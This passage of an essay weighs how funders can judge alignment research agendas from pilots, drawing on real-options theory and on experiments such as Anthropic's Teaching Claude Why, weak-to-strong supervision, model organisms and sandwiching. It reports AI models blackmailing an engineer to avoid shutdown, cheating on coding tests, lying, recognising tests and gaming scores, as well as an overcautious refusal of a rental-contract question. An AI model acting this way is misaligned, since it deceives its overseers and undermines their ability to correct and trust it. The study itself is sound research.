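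Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982 and companies pulled out. Resources' *Synfuels*, an earlier report, found seven projects still in negotiation, only one of which would have turned coal into liquid fuel. Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984 and closed it in April 1986, despite the promise in the law. By then nobody had built a coal-fuel plant of the size Weitzman and colleagues had in mind.

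The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, did get built, and *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that it had met the performance criteria for commercial production. Its owners had invested about $493 million of their own money, according to GAO. They withdrew from the project in August 1985 and defaulted on a $1.54 billion government-guaranteed loan. The Energy Department had just turned down a further $720 million in price support because oil and gas prices were too low for the plant to make economic sense.

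Great Plains was about as realistic as a test of the technology could be, and the technology worked. But the plant's value depended on the price of oil, which anyone could follow without building a plant. Weitzman and colleagues' model had taken the future oil price as given, so their programme would remove uncertainty only about the cost of making the fuel. They did say that the programme would be a mistake if oil prices didn't rise.

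The case also shows that a government can stop a large project, even one it has promised to keep. But Congress seems to have needed a market collapse, a budget deficit and four years without results before it stopped this one, and most research projects never produce such clear evidence of failure.

### Why projects are hard to stop

Adner and Levinthal warn not only about options that nobody abandons but also about projects whose goals change along the way. Suppose a team tries to detect deception in AI models, fails, notices that its tool is quite good at finding ordinary software bugs, and proposes to work on that instead. The new plan may be sensible, but the funder can no longer use the original criteria to decide whether to stop, and the team can change direction again if the new plan fails.

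Adner and Levinthal argue that the more freely a project can change its technology or its intended use, the less it behaves like an option. There is no longer a structured way to decide whether to stop, and the project becomes a series of payments, each leading to the next. They think option reasoning suits a foreign factory or a licence better than a new technology with many possible uses.

Executives and project managers also see the decision differently. An executive with options on twenty projects can let one lapse fairly easily, but a project's manager may have a career that depends on it and knows little about what else the money could fund. Research projects also have no expiry date. In theory, a longer life makes an option more valuable, so a firm that leaves the date open can easily overvalue the project.

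*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply by McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow in the same journal issue, argues that this is far too narrow. A funder can also expand, delay, shrink or redirect a project, and all of these choices have value. People learn as a project goes on, so criteria fixed at the start are based on less knowledge than they will have later. A failed project may still teach the organisation something very valuable.

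They also thought that firms have better ways to stop a bad project than rigid criteria. A firm can have someone other than the project's founder evaluate it, publicly announce a spending limit, or make failure less threatening to the people involved. In one of their examples, a team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, the short-range wireless technology. After advice from McGrath, the team started with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it was. The firm later shut the venture down and folded the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

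Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics had treated the tradeoff between stopping efficiently and keeping unexpected discoveries as a simple problem of implementation. Paying for access to a known set of later investments differs from experimenting in the hope of discovering new ones.

The debate then subsided. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent review that defends real options, concedes that they appeared to have lost the exchange and that their use in management research began to stagnate. It argues that their main strength is helping managers make better sequences of decisions, and that the theory can accommodate learning, organisational constraints and bias.

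McGrath and colleagues are surely right that redirecting a project can be valuable. But to justify a pilot by its option value, a funder has to say in advance how likely it is to stop, which is very hard when the project's definition of success can always change. Overestimating that likelihood can wipe out the pilot's value. In the earlier example, the project had an average reward of 10, the pilot cost 1 and the scale-up cost 12. When the pilot moved the estimate by 6 in either direction, the funder came out 1 ahead, assuming it always stopped after bad news. If it instead carries on one time in four, the gain disappears, and if it does so more often, it would have been better off without the pilot.

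Adner and Levinthal suggest identifying firms that really use options by whether they abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms do. An alignment funder could apply this test to itself by counting how many agendas it piloted but chose not to expand, and how many of those decisions resulted from something the pilot found.

### When the news is noisy

A funder who is good at stopping projects can still stop the wrong ones. A project has no market price at the end of a pilot, so the funder has to estimate its value from results that may be ambiguous.

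Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014), in *Real Real Options*, model this problem. A firm pays for an option and waits while the project's value drifts up or down. When it has to decide, it sees the true value plus random noise, moves its estimate part of the way towards what it sees, and invests if the estimate is higher than the cost. Their example is a drug company that has finished a Phase III trial, but whose data on benefits and side effects are too complicated to show clearly how much the drug will earn.

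In the standard theory, more uncertainty makes an option more valuable. That held in their simulations for uncertainty about how the project would turn out, but noise in the final reading lowered the option's value, even when the firm made the best possible use of the evidence. Most of the loss came from good projects that the firm turned down rather than bad ones that it paid for. Firms that were too slow to change their minds missed even more good projects.

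Their real-world example is Xerox. Its PARC laboratory invented much of what went into modern personal computers, but the company failed to bring most of it to market.

The balance between the two kinds of error probably depends on the simulations' settings. Investing cost about 28% more than the project's starting value, so the firm began with a reason not to invest. A funder that began with a reason to invest might make the opposite error more often.

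The published version, *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2018), reaches the stronger conclusion that greater uncertainty can lower an option's value so much that committing to a project works better than staying flexible.

Being free to stop can leave a funder worse off if the funder trusts a weak result, even though the funder never has to stop. In the earlier example, an agenda has a 30% chance of being worth 100 and costs 15 to scale up, so a funder who commits without a pilot gains 15 on average. Suppose the funder instead pays 1 for a pilot that is right 60% of the time, and always acts on the result. Out of 100 such agendas, the funder avoids 42 of the 70 bad ones but also drops 12 of the 30 good ones, and the average gain falls to about 10. A funder who paid for the pilot but ignored the result would gain 14 on average.

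This makes the advice to set strict milestones look riskier. Strict milestones protect a funder from projects that never end, but if they measure promise poorly, they can lead the funder to end promising projects and continue weak ones. The drug industry can be strict partly because Phase II trials test something close to what the company wants to know.

### Where alignment research fits

Of these fields, animal testing is probably the most similar to alignment research. Today's AI models are available and fairly cheap to experiment on, but they differ from the systems people worry about most in ways nobody can fully list. A method that works on today's models has passed something like a mouse study. If the comparison holds, a funder should expect more good results to follow good early ones for a while, but should be much less confident that the method will eventually work on the systems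 people worry about most.

Alignment researchers have an advantage over researchers who test drugs in mice, because each generation of AI models is likely to be closer to the systems that matter. They can repeat an experiment on every new generation and see whether the benefit shrinks, as it did for stroke drugs. They can also get results in weeks or months, while treatments that move from animals to people typically take five years to do so.

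In other respects, alignment research is worse off than drug development. Success rates for drugs are available because thousands of programmes have reached an end that everyone recognises. No alignment method has yet been tested on a near-transformative system, which would be the equivalent of a Phase III trial, so nobody can calculate how often success on current models leads to success on such systems. Drug companies also know roughly how their patients differ from their mice, while alignment researchers have to guess how near-transformative systems will differ from current models.

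An alignment method's value also depends on outside conditions, much as an oil field's value depends on the price of oil. A method could do everything its inventors hoped and still end up with little value, because developers build AI in a way that the method doesn't fit or because another method does the job more cheaply. A pilot can't reveal much about either, so the funder would have to learn about them by watching the rest of the field.

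## Why might the worth of alignment research stay hidden until AI is far more capable?

People who expect the worth of alignment research to stay hidden until AI is far more capable give at least seven reasons. Each suggests that a pilot's result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so would barely change a funder's estimate. But the reasons don't all apply to the same agendas, and most of them weaken encouraging results as evidence more than discouraging ones.

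### Nobody can safely observe the real outcome

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, UK AISI, May 2026) argues that researchers cannot put a very capable AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to rely on proxies instead, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. If that judgement is wrong, a research agenda could do well on every proxy for years and still fail.

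In most sciences, later work exposes mistaken beliefs. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after a developer has released a dangerous system that it believed was safe.

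Relying on proxies limits how high a pilot's likelihood ratio can be. Suppose 90% of the agendas that would eventually work do well on a proxy, but so do 60% of those that would fail. Doing well in the pilot would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, even if the pilot measured the proxy perfectly. In the earlier example of an agenda with a 10% chance of being worth 100, the funder needed a ratio of about 1.59 to scale up. A bigger pilot wouldn't help, because the proxy would still be too weak a predictor of the outcome.

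More pilots might not help either. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimated chance of success from 10% to about 87%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption about how models work, they may be little more informative than a single result, which would raise it to about 14%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI agents do more of the research, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

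Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answers an earlier version of the argument, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. Christiano accepts that developers may have only one chance to align a system powerful enough to be catastrophic, but argues that they can still learn something beforehand. Researchers can build toy versions of the failures they fear, and they can check whether interpretability is getting closer to standards it can't yet meet. Christiano concedes that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to run these experiments or to draw the right lesson from them.

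Proxies have also been somewhat informative in practice. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave in invented scenarios and a third judges the results. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, but other tests and users' impressions also suggested that alignment had improved.

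That agreement has some value, but perhaps not much outside the situations auditors thought to try. Bowkis and colleagues report that a later model, Opus 4.7, tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

### People may lose the ability to check

Irving expects a "phase shift" for a different reason, which is that people will often be unable to judge a model's work once it passes human level. A method that had relied on good human judgement without anyone noticing could then stop working, so its earlier success would be weak evidence of how it will perform beyond that point.

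Irving told 80,000 Hours that a program trained to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength soon picks up moves that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong player. Irving, a fairly good amateur, has noticed the same thing after too many games against weak players. A model trained against human judges who are weaker than it is may likewise learn to satisfy the judges instead of doing the task well.

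Irving's other example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that mostly answered factual questions. Its developers had trained it to be fairly good at avoiding racist statements, but this behaviour did not carry over when they also trained it to write poetry. Sparrow still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote vile poems about race.

Both failures were easy to see. Sparrow's developers could read the poems and change the training, which Irving says people generally have to do when a model is used in a new domain. The worry is about a domain where nobody can tell from the model's output that it has failed.

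Christiano doubts that there will be a sudden jump of this kind. Developers keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase, rather than training a weak one and hoping its behaviour survives a leap to great intelligence. Leike adds that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to check its work, because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, so could the model.

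Leike also admits that progress will be much harder once people can't understand what models are doing. Irving answered a similar argument, that more capable models will generalise better, by describing a recent experience. Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had refused to help with a question about a rental contract, apparently mistaking it for a cyberattack. He expects generalisation to improve but doesn't think anyone should count on it.

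Gradual progress is also less reassuring for a funder than for a researcher. If a method has a 90% chance of continuing to work with each new generation of models, it has only a 59% chance of still working after five. Researchers can repair it whenever it breaks, but they will learn whether the repairs work only as new models arrive, so a funder can't find this out from a pilot on today's models.

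A funder can decide whether to pay for a pilot without settling this dispute. Suppose the pilot would be right 80% of the time if conditions stay similar and 50% of the time if they change. If the two cases are equally likely, it would be right 65% of the time, just short of the 66% or so that the pilot in the earlier example needed to repay its cost. So the funder in that example should pay for the pilot only if it thinks conditions are at least slightly more likely to stay similar than to change.

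### Some methods need better models

Some alignment methods rely on AI models to do the difficult part, such as finding flaws in another model's work, and may work only with very capable models. If today's models aren't good enough, such a method can fail in a pilot even though it would work later, so an early failure can also be misleading. The short debates Irving described, which fail after a few turns, could be an example.

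Leike reports that for much of 2025, Anthropic's researchers worked on overseeing models on hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much with the tasks for which they had reliable answers, so their methods had nothing to improve. If that is right, the failure is better evidence about the choice of tasks than about the methods.

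Suppose only 10% of good agendas of this kind and 5% of bad ones would succeed on today's models. A failure would then lower a 10% chance of eventual success only to 9.5%. A success would raise it to 18%, but only about one attempt in 18 would succeed.

Unlike the worry about human judgement, this problem should fade as models improve, and it may be fading already. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in late 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that models were becoming capable enough for some of these methods to start working. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions had worked better than expected. If a method keeps failing as models improve, the models' limited capability becomes a less plausible explanation.

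Some failures in alignment research can't be explained by AI's limited capabilities. Barnes found that a dishonest debater could win with a hopelessly complicated argument, but the debaters were people, who could already keep up a long debate.

### Models may recognise a test

A model can behave well in a test because it is well aligned or because it has recognised the test. Hubinger saw signs in late 2025 that models were getting better at telling when someone was evaluating them. If this continues, badly aligned models could pass tests almost as often as well-aligned ones.

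Researchers might accidentally reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, but the same information can leak through subtler clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

Suppose 90% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones pass a test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of the bad agendas that would have failed pass instead because the models detect the test, the share of bad agendas that pass rises to 65% and the ratio falls to about 1.4. A failure is still fairly strong evidence, but it is now 3.5 times as common among bad agendas as among good ones, down from 7 times.

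According to Leike, Anthropic found that one set of Opus 4.5's training data was making the model much more aware of tests, and removed that data. The finished model was less aware of tests and also better behaved. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals, and estimated that test awareness had affected the results much less than the real improvement in alignment had. This is good evidence that test awareness hadn't made Anthropic's results meaningless by the end of 2025. But it is one company's best guess about its own model, and Leike doesn't extend it to other companies' models.

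Looking inside models may also be a longer-term answer. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly, but there is no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the pretence. An agenda that can be judged from a model's internal workings would then suffer less from this problem than one that depends entirely on behaviour. Christiano argues more generally that researchers can study how models deceive people before any model is good enough at it to be dangerous. If they solve deception, they can then study whatever it was hiding.

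### Later systems may be built differently

A method that works on language models may depend on how they work, so it may not transfer if the first near-transformative systems work differently. Those systems might, for example, learn mostly by adding to a memory instead of changing their internal settings, or learn to act in the world before they learn much about it. Christiano reads Yudkowsky's pessimism as depending partly on the prediction that AI will change a great deal, and many others in AI safety also expect dangerous systems to differ from today's.

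A change of this kind has already happened once. As Transformer recounts, prominent AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. The leading approach at the time was trial and error, as when AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself millions of times. Developers then began training models on enormous amounts of human writing, which also gave the models a good understanding of human values. An agenda for teaching values to a system that knew nothing about people could have been excellent in 2019 and lost much of its purpose a few years later.

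A later change did less damage. Developers began adding much more trial-and-error training on top of training on human writing, and several of the resulting models behaved badly. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tests and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In 2025 Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. By Leike's account, fairly simple fixes then worked so well that the memo's concerns no longer held up.

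Much alignment research should remain useful even if a very different kind of system replaces today's language models. Researchers can run a test for lying on any system that answers questions, and they can repeat most training experiments on any new kind of system they know how to train. Interpretability methods that break a model's activity into a small number of active parts may also carry over. Today's language models will probably help people build and monitor whatever replaces them. Research that relies on reading a model's written reasoning would be the least likely to carry over, since a new kind of system might not write any.

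However, most of this is about tools and questions surviving, rather than results. A lie detector that someone can run on a new system may still be wrong about that system. Reusable tools make research more valuable in itself, but a funder who is paying for option value also needs the pilot's evidence about the agenda's promise to carry over. To the extent that it doesn't, good and bad results both become weaker evidence, with likelihood ratios closer to 1, because an agenda that fails on language models might still work on their successors.

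Christiano thought in 2022 that confident predictions of radical change were probably wrong. He looks right so far, because the leading systems of late 2026 are still language models with a lot of additional training.

### Researchers pick problems where progress shows

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate and has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

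Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that is likely to matter. But funders can easily see that he is making progress on something, while the effect of his work on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on whatever is easiest, so visible progress is a biased sign of an agenda's worth.

If people only propose pilots they expect to succeed, they will report progress on perhaps 95% of good agendas and 90% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio of a success would be about 1.06. Alice's failure wouldn't be very informative either. It would show that her problem is hard, which is no reason to think a solution would be worth less.

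In the essay, Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working under the streetlight, and leaves the case for this to other posts. A critical reviewer on the same forum objects that much of what Wentworth describes is just sensible prioritisation, since people should consider whether a problem can be solved. The reviewer also cites a comment by Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth's own model allows that the easy problems may be the right ones.

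Still, Christiano, who is much more hopeful about experiments, agrees that people drift towards tractable problems and that many alignment projects don't address the key difficulties. So the bias is probably real, even if Wentworth exaggerates its effects. A funder can partly correct it by deciding which problem matters before asking for proposals. Then at least an encouraging result won't be due to the researchers having picked an easier problem.

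### Easy and hard versions of the problem can look alike

Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. To explain why, Hubinger borrows a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The scale runs from aligning AI being as hard as building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science.

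We would expect developers to have found and fixed most of the misbehaviour they have seen so far whether alignment is easy or as hard as the Apollo programme, because that misbehaviour was easy to detect. Models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, and researchers could draw out the bad behaviour with made-up scenarios. The success of current methods therefore does little to show how hard alignment is, or which research agendas would be needed if it is hard.

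Suppose developers had a 95% chance of getting this far if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Their success would then be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

But evidence has changed Hubinger's mind about one danger. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways in which training could produce a seriously misaligned model, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

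- Training on human writing might be enough by itself (5–10%).
- Further training might accidentally bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned from that writing (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward models for seeking power (20–25%).

By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because developers had trained much larger models on human writing without running into the problem. The second danger had appeared, but only in forms that were easy to spot. The third, which Hubinger considered the most worrying, had hardly appeared, because developers had not yet done much training of that kind.

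This suggests that some of the uncertainty resolves before the end. Evidence about each danger can emerge when developers begin the kind of training that might cause it. A pilot aimed at the first danger would have had an answer within a couple of years, while a pilot aimed at the third could have produced encouraging results in that time without encountering the real problem.

Good news can't be dismissed entirely, because if a serious failure in 2025 would have been evidence that alignment is hard, the absence of one must be at least some evidence that it is easy. Researchers seem to differ on how strong that evidence is. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. That lowers the odds by a factor of between 8 and 19. Hubinger had seen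 much the same models and still thought there were strong reasons to take seriously the possibility that alignment is hard. Neither published a calculation, so it is hard to tell which step in their reasoning differs.

### Can any experiment on present models help?

This disagreement predates the models people now argue about. In an online exchange around 2021 about the value of experiments, a machine-learning researcher debated people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The researcher predicted, and offered to bet, that MIRI's staff would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the researcher did, and would consider nearly all such experiments not worth doing.

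A defender of MIRI gave two explanations. People there trust their reasoning about how very capable AI would have to behave, so an experiment that comes out as they expect doesn't change their minds. They also expect such AI to be quite unlike current models, so when they can't predict a result, they usually see a reason it won't apply to more capable AI. Together, these views leave few experiments that could be informative.

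As a counterexample, the researcher cited the question of whether larger models cope better or worse than small ones with situations that differ from their training. Experts had disagreed beforehand, and the researcher had wrongly expected larger models to do worse. A sceptic replied that neither answer had any clear bearing on alignment. The sceptic argued that more capable systems will obviously be better at applying their abilities in new situations, and that the danger is that their good behaviour won't carry over equally well.

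The sceptic was right that a surprising result can be irrelevant, and a funder should care about relevance. But the sceptic made an exception for a Redwood Research project that tried to teach a model to avoid violence, because it might show what the model had learned instead of the intended rule. So even someone who dismissed most experiments thought a well-chosen one could clarify part of the problem. The objection applies more to the experiments researchers usually choose than to experiments in general.

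In another discussion in 2021, about how to prepare for the last few years before AI transforms the world, people considered the claim that it's hard to tell so far in advance which alignment work is good. One participant agreed but doubted that it would get easier with time. The participant thought that good work would be easier to recognise a week before transformative AI arrives only if alignment research itself had advanced, and that it would more likely be just as hard.

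The same participant couldn't think of any safety research that was possible on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, but not on the much smaller GPT-1. Since then, better models have clearly made new kinds of research possible, such as automated auditing, which needs a model that can carry out an investigation. But if good work becomes recognisable only through progress in alignment research, funders who plan to wait still need someone to pay for that progress first.

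### What bad news is still worth

Reliance on proxies, the limits of human judgement and test awareness all weaken the evidence from positive results more than the evidence from negative ones. A method that fails while people can still check a model's work will probably fail when they can't, and if a model misbehaves in a test that it recognises, there is little reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere. Irving is relying on this difference. Resolution hopes for some positive results, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that it would also count the discovery of an obstacle to alignment as a success.

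Negative early results are less reliable for methods that need better models or might suit a different kind of system. They are also no use to a funder who wasn't going to scale up anyway. A sceptical funder needs positive results it can believe, and most of these arguments imply that early research won't provide them.

Pilots should become more informative as AI improves, because the models they use are getting closer to the systems that matter. In January 2026 Leike thought that an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability was in sight, and reported that Claude already wrote nearly all of the team's research code. Irving, who is far less optimistic about alignment, told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. If they are right, a pilot on the best models of late 2026 should be more informative than the same pilot would have been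 on Sparrow. But Irving's phase shift would still lie ahead, and a funder who got promising results would have much less time to act on them.

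## How can work on today's models reveal anything about later ones?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment researchers have to simulate a world with superintelligent AI before it exists, and listed three ways to do it. They can study the strongest existing models, which is mostly what AI companies do. They can design a small experiment that contains an obstacle they expect to meet later. Or they can describe the future system mathematically and work out how it would behave.

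Experiments on the strongest models are realistic, but they all take place before the phase shift that Irving expects. Small experiments and mathematical models can represent conditions after the shift, but only if their designers guessed those conditions correctly.

### Training the strongest models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes acted unethically to reach a goal when an invented scenario gave them the chance. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

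The team tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios similar to the test ones. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. This reduced misbehaviour in the test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

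This pilot would have been very successful by that test alone, but training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none.

The training that did carry over looked quite different from the test. In it, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the user faced the temptation, not the AI. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this training lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without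 that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Two methods therefore reached the same score, but only one improved the model's behaviour more widely. A funder who saw only the score couldn't have told them apart, so the score's likelihood ratio was about 1. The audit was the informative part of the experiment because the team hadn't trained for it. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on the test can do harm by hiding the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

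They also looked for the cause. One possibility was that some of the training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. Another was that the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, hadn't covered situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned from dramatic stories about AIs. The evidence favoured the second explanation. For instance, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

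An explanation like this can be more useful to a funder than a good score, because researchers can use it to predict what will happen in untested cases. If old stories about AI were part of the problem, better stories should help even if they never mention blackmail. The team trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

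Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, but Anthropic has since applied the techniques to every model it has released from Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements. This is decent evidence that the techniques transfer across a few generations of models, although Anthropic changed other parts of the training at the same time. The gains also lasted through a further round of trial-and-error training, but that round was designed to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

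Few small grants could pay for a study like this one, because the team needed early versions of Claude and Anthropic's own training system. Access may also get harder. Resolution's founders expect some of the best models to stay private for long periods, and they think AI companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security.

### Letting a weak model supervise a strong one

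*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced an experiment in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then labels new questions, with some mistakes, and the researchers train a much larger model on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could have done.

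The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the student is the large model that learned from the small one, and the ceiling is the copy that learned from correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not hurt the student's performance.

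In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of the older GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. But results were poor on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to alignment. The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept.

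Later experiments show how much the result depends on the task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a student with 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). With GPT-2 as its supervisor, the student scored 77.9% on science questions, compared with 64.7% for the supervisor and a ceiling of 93.4%. It therefore recovered 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, or 46%. The researchers also tried a selective method, in which the student first predicts whether it knows an answer and, if so, learns from its own answer instead of the supervisor's.

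| Task | GPT-2 supervisor, ordinary method | GPT-2 supervisor, selective method | Stronger supervisor, ordinary method | Stronger supervisor, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 46% | 65% | 45% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 4% | 15% | 18% | 41% |
| Commonsense questions about a text | 21% | 35% | 21% | 45% |

A funder who saw only the results on the science questions would be far too optimistic about the other two tasks. On all three tasks, the selective method also recovered less of the gap when the supervisor was weaker, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that people will supervise superintelligence this way. The confidence technique that did so well in 2023 left the student worse than GPT-2 on the yes-or-no questions.

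The highest score so far comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to predict which chat replies people prefer, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

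The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding tasks. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse on code. The team then used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the top ideas, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 with the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which was small enough to be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked Sonnet for its judgements in too crude a way, so the idea may still be good. But a funder who had scaled it up because of the 0.78 would have seen no clear gain on the first large model.

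The scores may be somewhat inflated. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some selected runs that had scored well by chance. In mathematics, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which let them score well without solving the supervision problem.

PGR also assumes that students learn best from correct answers, which isn't always true of preferences. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), students learned from a tiny model's labels on questions about subjects such as baking and philosophy. They scored 56.6% on average against a common baseline, while students that learned directly from human labels scored 53.9%. Another AI model was the judge, so it is unclear whether people would have agreed.

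Good weak-to-strong results suggest that a strong model can often infer what its supervisor meant, at least when it has already learned the answer. It is less clear that this would hold for human supervisors, because a superhuman model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may learn human mistakes much more easily than GPT-2's.

### Creating the problem on purpose

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave in a known way, then test whether a method detects or removes the fault. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The advantage is that they know what is wrong with it, which nobody does for a model that may have become misaligned by accident.

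*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used four kinds of model organism to study a method that trains a model to give consistent answers. One kind behaved badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and another relied on misleading shortcuts in its data. A third exploited loopholes to get high scores, and the fourth agreed with users who were wrong. The method could strengthen misbehaviour instead of removing it.

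This result is useful for a pilot because it shows on cheap models how a plausible method can backfire, before anyone relies on it. It may also point to a remedy. Irving told 80,000 Hours about similar research in which training for consistency made a model's written reasoning secretive. In a later paper, much lighter training avoided the problem.

If a method succeeds on a model organism, the funder still has to ask whether the organism resembles a model that went wrong by itself. *How to train your model organism* (Szablewski et al., 2026) reports that interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the organism. A tool that seems to detect lying might instead be detecting traces of that training. The paper recommends checking that an organism's internal activity and written reasoning look natural. A funder could also ask for tests on organisms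 that different teams made in different ways.

### Putting non-experts in charge

In another kind of small experiment, people use an oversight technique to supervise a model on a subject they don't know well. Experts supervise it too, and the researchers measure how much the technique reduces the difference between the two groups' results. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software. Users who can't fully say what they want, or check the result, guide a model as it writes a plan for a program. The aim is for them to do nearly as well as an expert would.

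Barnes's physics debates had much the same design and exposed an obstacle that debate researchers hadn't foreseen. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found problems. In one of its studies, people researched online whether long answers from GPT-4 were true, and half of the people received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check. The study concluded that it is hard to usefully help people who know that an AI is usually right but sometimes wrong.

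As with most early tests, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. A good result matters only if experts will relate to later models roughly as non-experts relate to current ones. The experiment will also become harder to run as models improve, because it needs tasks that experts still understand better than the model does.

### Extending a trend

Experiments on models at many levels of ability might show a trend that an experiment at one level can't. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had 14 models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it.

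They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

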